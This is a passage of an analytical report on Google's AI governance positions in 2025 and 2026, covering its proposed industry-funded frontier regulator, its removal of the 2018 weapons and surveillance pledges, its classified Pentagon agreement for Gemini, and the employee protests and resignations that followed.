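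Walker announced the decision in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, a short post that spends much of its length on his reservations. He feared that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets "could chill European model development and deployment". He also said that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034 if it spread quickly. The Act binds Google whether or not it signs the code, and signing gives it an agreed way to show compliance, so the decision is consistent with continued lobbying. Walker promised that Google would work with the EU's AI Office to keep the code "proportionate".

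In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and delaying its rules for high-risk systems. In its main policy paper of 2026, Google took no position on the delay but asked for reciprocity, under which other governments would automatically accept models that an American body had verified. If the EU agreed, Google could avoid a separate European check. Gondwe warned that countries with little say in the American standard, particularly in Africa, Latin America and Asia, would end up adopting it anyway.

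### A regulator for frontier models

By June 2026 the federal government had several AI policy plans to choose from. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) described one week that brought a White House executive order, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and a proposal from OpenAI. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with frontier safety laws and said that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases on criteria it had not specified. A company facing such conditions has reason to want a regulator with a known procedure.

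Google published its plan on 25 June in Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). It proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. One of its models is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The system would work roughly as follows:

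1. A company joins when it develops a frontier model. At first this could mean a model that took 10^26 calculations to train. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction would soon replace that threshold.
2. Each member publishes a safety framework, with levels of risk, safeguards for each level, security for unreleased models and a plan for serious incidents.
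3. Independent auditors check every year whether the company has followed its framework. The company may fix problems before the auditors finish their report, which goes to the FARO in confidence.
4. Before releasing a materially new model, the company attests to the FARO that it has followed the framework.
5. Once the FARO has standards for the models themselves, it could require audits against those.

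Until the last step, auditors would check whether a company had followed its own rules but would not judge the rules themselves. Walker's (2026) blog post, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary" and did not mention that Google was open to compulsory ones later.

Google argues that an industry body could pay enough to hire experts and could change its standards faster than Congress can change a statute. Gondwe worries about its independence, since the companies would fund it, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He wants a board with a public-interest majority, independently administered funding and public summaries of the audits. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed a similar objection, that big companies might use such a body to keep out competitors. Walker called this the right kind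 of question and said the body's designers should learn from existing regulators' boards and incentives, but he proposed no particular safeguard.

Federal supervision is therefore the main protection in the plan. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch, by early 2027, a standards body without government oversight.

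Google also softened its language on state regulation. In the June paper, it did not explicitly ask for preemption, saying only that Washington should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. It said it had supported state laws that require safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. This was probably a small concession, because Google already had such a framework and federal leadership could still end in preemption. OpenAI was more explicit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it wanted Congress to write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

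### The slowdown and the Paris Call

Google's executives and its company documents differ on a slowdown. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on his own Substack in July 2026, also proposes a standards body like FINRA. Laboratories would at first voluntarily give it their models up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass its tests to sell in the United States. If the danger were serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. Google's June paper does not include this power. When Kevin Frazier, the host of *Scaling Laws*, asked about a kill switch, Walker preferred standards and testing that would prevent a "break glass" moment.

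In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for slowing development. It included outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and coordination between companies and governments, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Hassabis backed the plan's direction on X but thought the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). OpenAI had gone further as a company. Days before Amodei's essay, its head of global affairs wrote on its site that the company would push for international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop".

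On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta and the United States did not, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. Google has asked for much the same, so the broad aim does not explain why it did not sign. It may have preferred to wait for Washington or to avoid another set of tests abroad, but this is a guess.

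Google does not appear to have explained on its blog Hassabis's support for the slowdown or the company's absence from Paris. Google's list of policy news up to 24 September includes posts on the midterm elections and AI in space, but no title about a slowdown. Its policy page, *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, mentioned neither subject in late November.

Hassabis's post on X was a personal statement. His July essay is harder to classify, because he signed it with his Google DeepMind title and Google included it in its policy news. That shows Google was willing to promote the essay, but not that it had adopted every proposal in it.

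### What stayed and what moved

Google's general case for regulation and its warning against too much caution hardly changed, but the company changed its position on institutions, state laws and payment for content.

| Subject | Earlier | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for regulation | "too important not to regulate" (Walker, 2023) | "too important not to regulate" |
| Cost of caution | "risk missing out on AI's substantial benefits" (Walker, 2023) | "the greatest risk of all would be missing out" |
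| New institutions | "leading companies could come together" (Walker, 2023) | "independent, industry-funded bodies that operate under federal oversight" |
| State laws | "a chaotic patchwork" (Google, 2025) | "we have supported initiatives in various states" |
| Content for training | "lengthy negotiations with data holders" (Google, 2025) | "new types of partnership and value-exchange models" |

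On slowing AI development, Walker wrote in 2023 that calls for a halt were "unlikely to be successful or effective". In 2026, Hassabis wrote of Amodei's plan that the "direction is correct". Walker was writing for the company and Hassabis for himself, so the difference does not show that Google's position has changed.

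## The dropped pledges and the military agreements, 2025 and 2026

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of four applications it had promised not to pursue. Marcus writes in *Google removes guidelines barring its AI from being used in surveillance* that Google was still making that promise on 30 January.

Manyika and Hassabis introduced the new principles on The Keyword in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. They first discussed the yearly progress report, then a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework, and then the principles. Google was updating the principles "to focus on three core tenets", they wrote. They did not use the words "weapon", "surveillance" or "military", or mention that the 2018 principles had included a list of things Google would not build.

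Google also added a short note, "We've made updates to our AI Principles", to the top of Pichai's 2018 post and sent readers to another site for the current version, as Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance* reported. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the news agency to the post by Manyika and Hassabis, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In the foreword to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), Google wrote that the updated principles "reflect what we're learning" and again did not mention the refusals. Pichai had called the 2018 principles "concrete standards", and Google should have said plainly that it was withdrawing part of them.

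### The old text and the new

The new *AI Principles* have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. On the points that matter most for military work, the two versions compare like this:

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Refused, if the principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Refused, if it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
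| Overall harm | Refused; risky work needs benefits that "substantially outweigh the risks" | No refusal; benefits should "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| International law and human rights | Refused, if the technology's purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One of four factors in judging likely uses | Not in the principles, but in the blog post |

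The new text keeps the test of benefits against risks almost word for word. The 2018 version also included three pledges that did not depend on this test, including one not to build weapons, however large their benefits. Under the new text, a weapon can pass the same test as any other product, and Google still weighs the benefits and risks itself.

The new human rights clause is weaker than the old one. Google now promises oversight and due diligence to align its work with user goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human ...". It does not say which of these takes priority if a customer's goals conflict with the law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because the old clause covered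 only technologies whose purpose was unlawful, while due diligence can also catch a lawful product that a customer uses unlawfully. Manyika and Hassabis wrote more firmly that Google's work would "stay consistent with" these principles of law, but they did so in the post, not in the principles themselves.

The distinction between custom and general-purpose work became more important because Google dropped most of the criteria that accompanied it. In 2018 Google also promised to consider the scale of a technology's impact and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use. The 2025 post mentions neither. It says only that Google will consider whether a job requires "bespoke research and development" or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". Ease of adaptation had been the main point of the employees who protested against Project Maven. A company that sells access to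 one very capable model has an obvious interest in a test based more on what it built for the customer than on what the customer can do with it.

### Google's reasons

Manyika and Hassabis began by writing that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones. This is a good reason to rewrite the 2018 text, because its weapons exclusion depended on a technology's "principal purpose", and a model that can plan a holiday or summarise an intelligence report doesn't really have one. But a missile guidance system still does, and Google could have kept refusing to build one while selling Gemini to everyone.

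They also pointed to common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. Google had based its progress report on a risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Shared standards are a reason for a company to replace its own procedures. But they mostly cover how to find and manage risks, and Google did not claim that any of them settles whether a company should make weapons.

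The remaining reasons were geopolitical. Google saw "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and believed that democracies should lead it. It therefore wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". There is a real argument here for dropping the refusal to work on weapons. If hostile states are arming themselves with AI, a democracy's army needs capable suppliers, and it will have worse suppliers if the best companies refuse.

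The argument doesn't justify dropping the other pledges. Google said democracies should lead in AI development because of values like "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", but those values give it little reason to stop ruling out surveillance that violates accepted norms or technology meant to violate human rights. The new principles also don't limit military work to democracies. Google could have allowed weapons for democratic governments, under stated conditions, and kept the other pledges.

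### Objections and a defence

On 19 February three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), they complained that the blog post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments". They asked seven questions, including whether Google was already developing anything that could count as a weapon and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before doing work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

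In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC objected to the "imprecise commitments" in the new text and wanted Google to honour the old ones. It noted that the change came shortly after President Trump overturned his predecessor's order on AI safety. Gizmodo went further and attributed the change to Trump's return to office. The timing fits that explanation, but Google's defence business had already been growing for years.

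Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, called the decision a "dangerous precedent" in *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law. It somewhat overstated the 2018 principles, which never ruled out all AI whose main purpose is surveillance. But it usefully pointed out that Google's workers had lost something: even if nobody outside knew how closely the company followed the principles, workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project.

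Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, disagreed. "I'm very glad that Google has changed its stance," he told TechCrunch at a conference for military veterans who start companies. Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge* reposts the interview.

The history of Maven gives his side some support. After Google withdrew, Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over the programme, and the Pentagon has since used it to select targets in the conflict with Iran. Google's refusal kept the company out of that work but did not prevent it. The refusal was not necessarily pointless, though, because the employees of 2018 had asked that their own company not build warfare technology, and for some years they largely got that.

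### Gemini at the Pentagon

In December 2022, while the exclusions were in force, Google became one of the suppliers under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion. After Google dropped the exclusions, its military work moved closer to its main AI models. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service powered by Gemini, in December 2025. In March 2026, Google supplied Gemini agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, for the Pentagon's three million staff on unclassified systems. This chronology comes from The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

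Between those two steps Google published its next yearly account, *Progress Report* (2026). It said the company's work "continues to be guided by our AI Principles", which Google had updated the year before to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". Its case studies include Gemini 3, security for browser agents, flood forecasts and screening for diabetic eye disease, all of which are civilian.

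By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military use of their models for any lawful purpose. A memo of 9 January gave contractors 180 days to agree, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner was a DeepMind researcher who was trying to stop Google from signing. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The administration declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI and xAI made their own agreements.

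In March 2026, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and other AI researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the brief and the company's 2018 decision to leave Maven.

On 27 April Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. The letter had more than 560 signatures in early reports and more than 600 in later ones. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and many people from Google DeepMind. They argued that Google cannot see how anyone uses its models on a classified network, so a promise about acceptable uses is worth little there. The only safe course, they said, was to "reject any classified workloads".

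The Information reported the next day that Google had signed.

### The classified agreement

Google Public Sector, which sells to governments, confirmed the agreement and described it as an extension of a contract from November. On 1 May the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

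The wording is less certain. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from a single anonymous source of The Information's. That first account described a deal without limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Later reports quoted such limits, along with three other terms:

- The Pentagon gets access to Google's models through an API, and Google does not develop custom models for it.
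- Google will help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- The agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

Under the reported limits, the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", either autonomous weapons (including target selection) or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control".

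Two lawyers doubted that the contract's wording would restrain anyone. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that "should not" expresses a wish, and that the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to make a decision after a target is identified and before the order to fire. OpenAI said it had kept full control of its safety systems in its own Pentagon contract.

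Even if the limits were binding, they would be narrower than the pledges Google dropped. They restrict surveillance only when it is domestic, so they don't protect people in other countries. They also allow autonomous weapons with appropriate oversight, while the 2018 text ruled out weapons whether or not a person controlled them.

The 2018 text might still have allowed this agreement. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, and API access to a widely available model is the kind of involvement that raised the least concern under the old factors. An opponent inside Google would have had to rely on the words "or implementation" and argue that a customer's main use of the model could make it an excluded technology, but could not have found out what that use was on a classified network.

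A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Google did not say this in the AI section of its blog. The section's feed from 2 April to 11 May 2026 covers the dates of the letter, the agreement and the Pentagon's announcement, but contains no posts about them. According to Turner, Google did not announce the agreement internally either.

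### The drone contest

On the day Google confirmed the agreement, Bloomberg reported that the company had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google had advanced in the contest before it told the government on 11 February that it would not continue. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

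If Bloomberg is right, Google still turns down some military work, although no published rule now requires it to. Turner, a harsh critic, conceded that the review process is sometimes effective. The two decisions also fit the distinction in the February 2025 post, since a voice-command system for drones is custom work, unlike API access to Gemini.

The distinction substantially limits what Google's own engineers build, but it limits the Pentagon's use of Gemini much less, because the Pentagon or another contractor can connect a general model to a weapon. Google publicly gave a different reason for the withdrawal, so outsiders cannot treat it as a precedent.

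### Turner's essay and the resignations

Turner left after the agreement and published his essay on 15 July 2026. Before the signing, he had written a 25-page proposal for government contracts that included red lines and a seven-member review body appointed by Google's chief scientist. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days. Management could overrule it, but any such decision would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees. Turner says that Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, that they never gave him an assessment, and that senior managers kept assuring him Google would not sign. These are Turner's own recollections of private conversations, though he did publish a general version of the proposal.

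Turner's best-known charge rests on public statements. In an interview after the February 2025 revision, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles", as Turner recounts in a shorter version for Transformer. Turner replied that Hassabis had announced the removal of the prohibitions, so the two statements could not both be true. The most charitable reading is that Hassabis meant the weighing of benefits against risks, which did survive, but his remark is wrong as a description of the whole text.

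Turner also responded to the argument that democracies must adopt military AI or lose to authoritarian states. He said a company can accept this and still negotiate over which uses it will support. He added that Google cannot apply its one remaining test, weighing benefits against harms, on a classified network, because doing so requires some knowledge of what the customer is doing. Google could reply that it weighs the likely uses before signing, as it does for any cloud customer, but that is harder when the contract allows every lawful use.

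Hassabis, Dean and Google DeepMind signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argued that anyone who had signed should explain how staying at Google was consistent with the pledge, openly give it up, or leave. Dean left in August. Turner welcomed his departure but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon.

Others did give the contracts as their reason. According to Collins's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026), a Google director who left in June said that "Google management has lost its moral compass". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) noted that in October the BBC interviewed several people who had resigned from Google DeepMind or were about to.

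Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned from Google DeepMind. She objected to Google's work for both the American and the Israeli militaries. She wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Her test was close to Google's own, but she reached the opposite conclusion. Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract, raises the same problem of control as the Pentagon agreement. Its terms forbid Google and Amazon to shut down their services or deny them to particular government bodies, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

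Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who had resigned earlier that month, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report, also gives Google's reply. The company said that it reviews all its public-sector contracts by a consistent process, which includes following its acceptable-use policy and AI Principles, and that employees can raise concerns safely and without retaliation. Reviewing contracts does not answer Kirsch's complaint, which was mainly about what happens after Google signs them. The AI Principles also no longer rule out any particular use.

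Liguori spoke out despite a contract that, she told the BBC, in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. By early November Google had reversed its position on gagging former staff, and Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring about the change.
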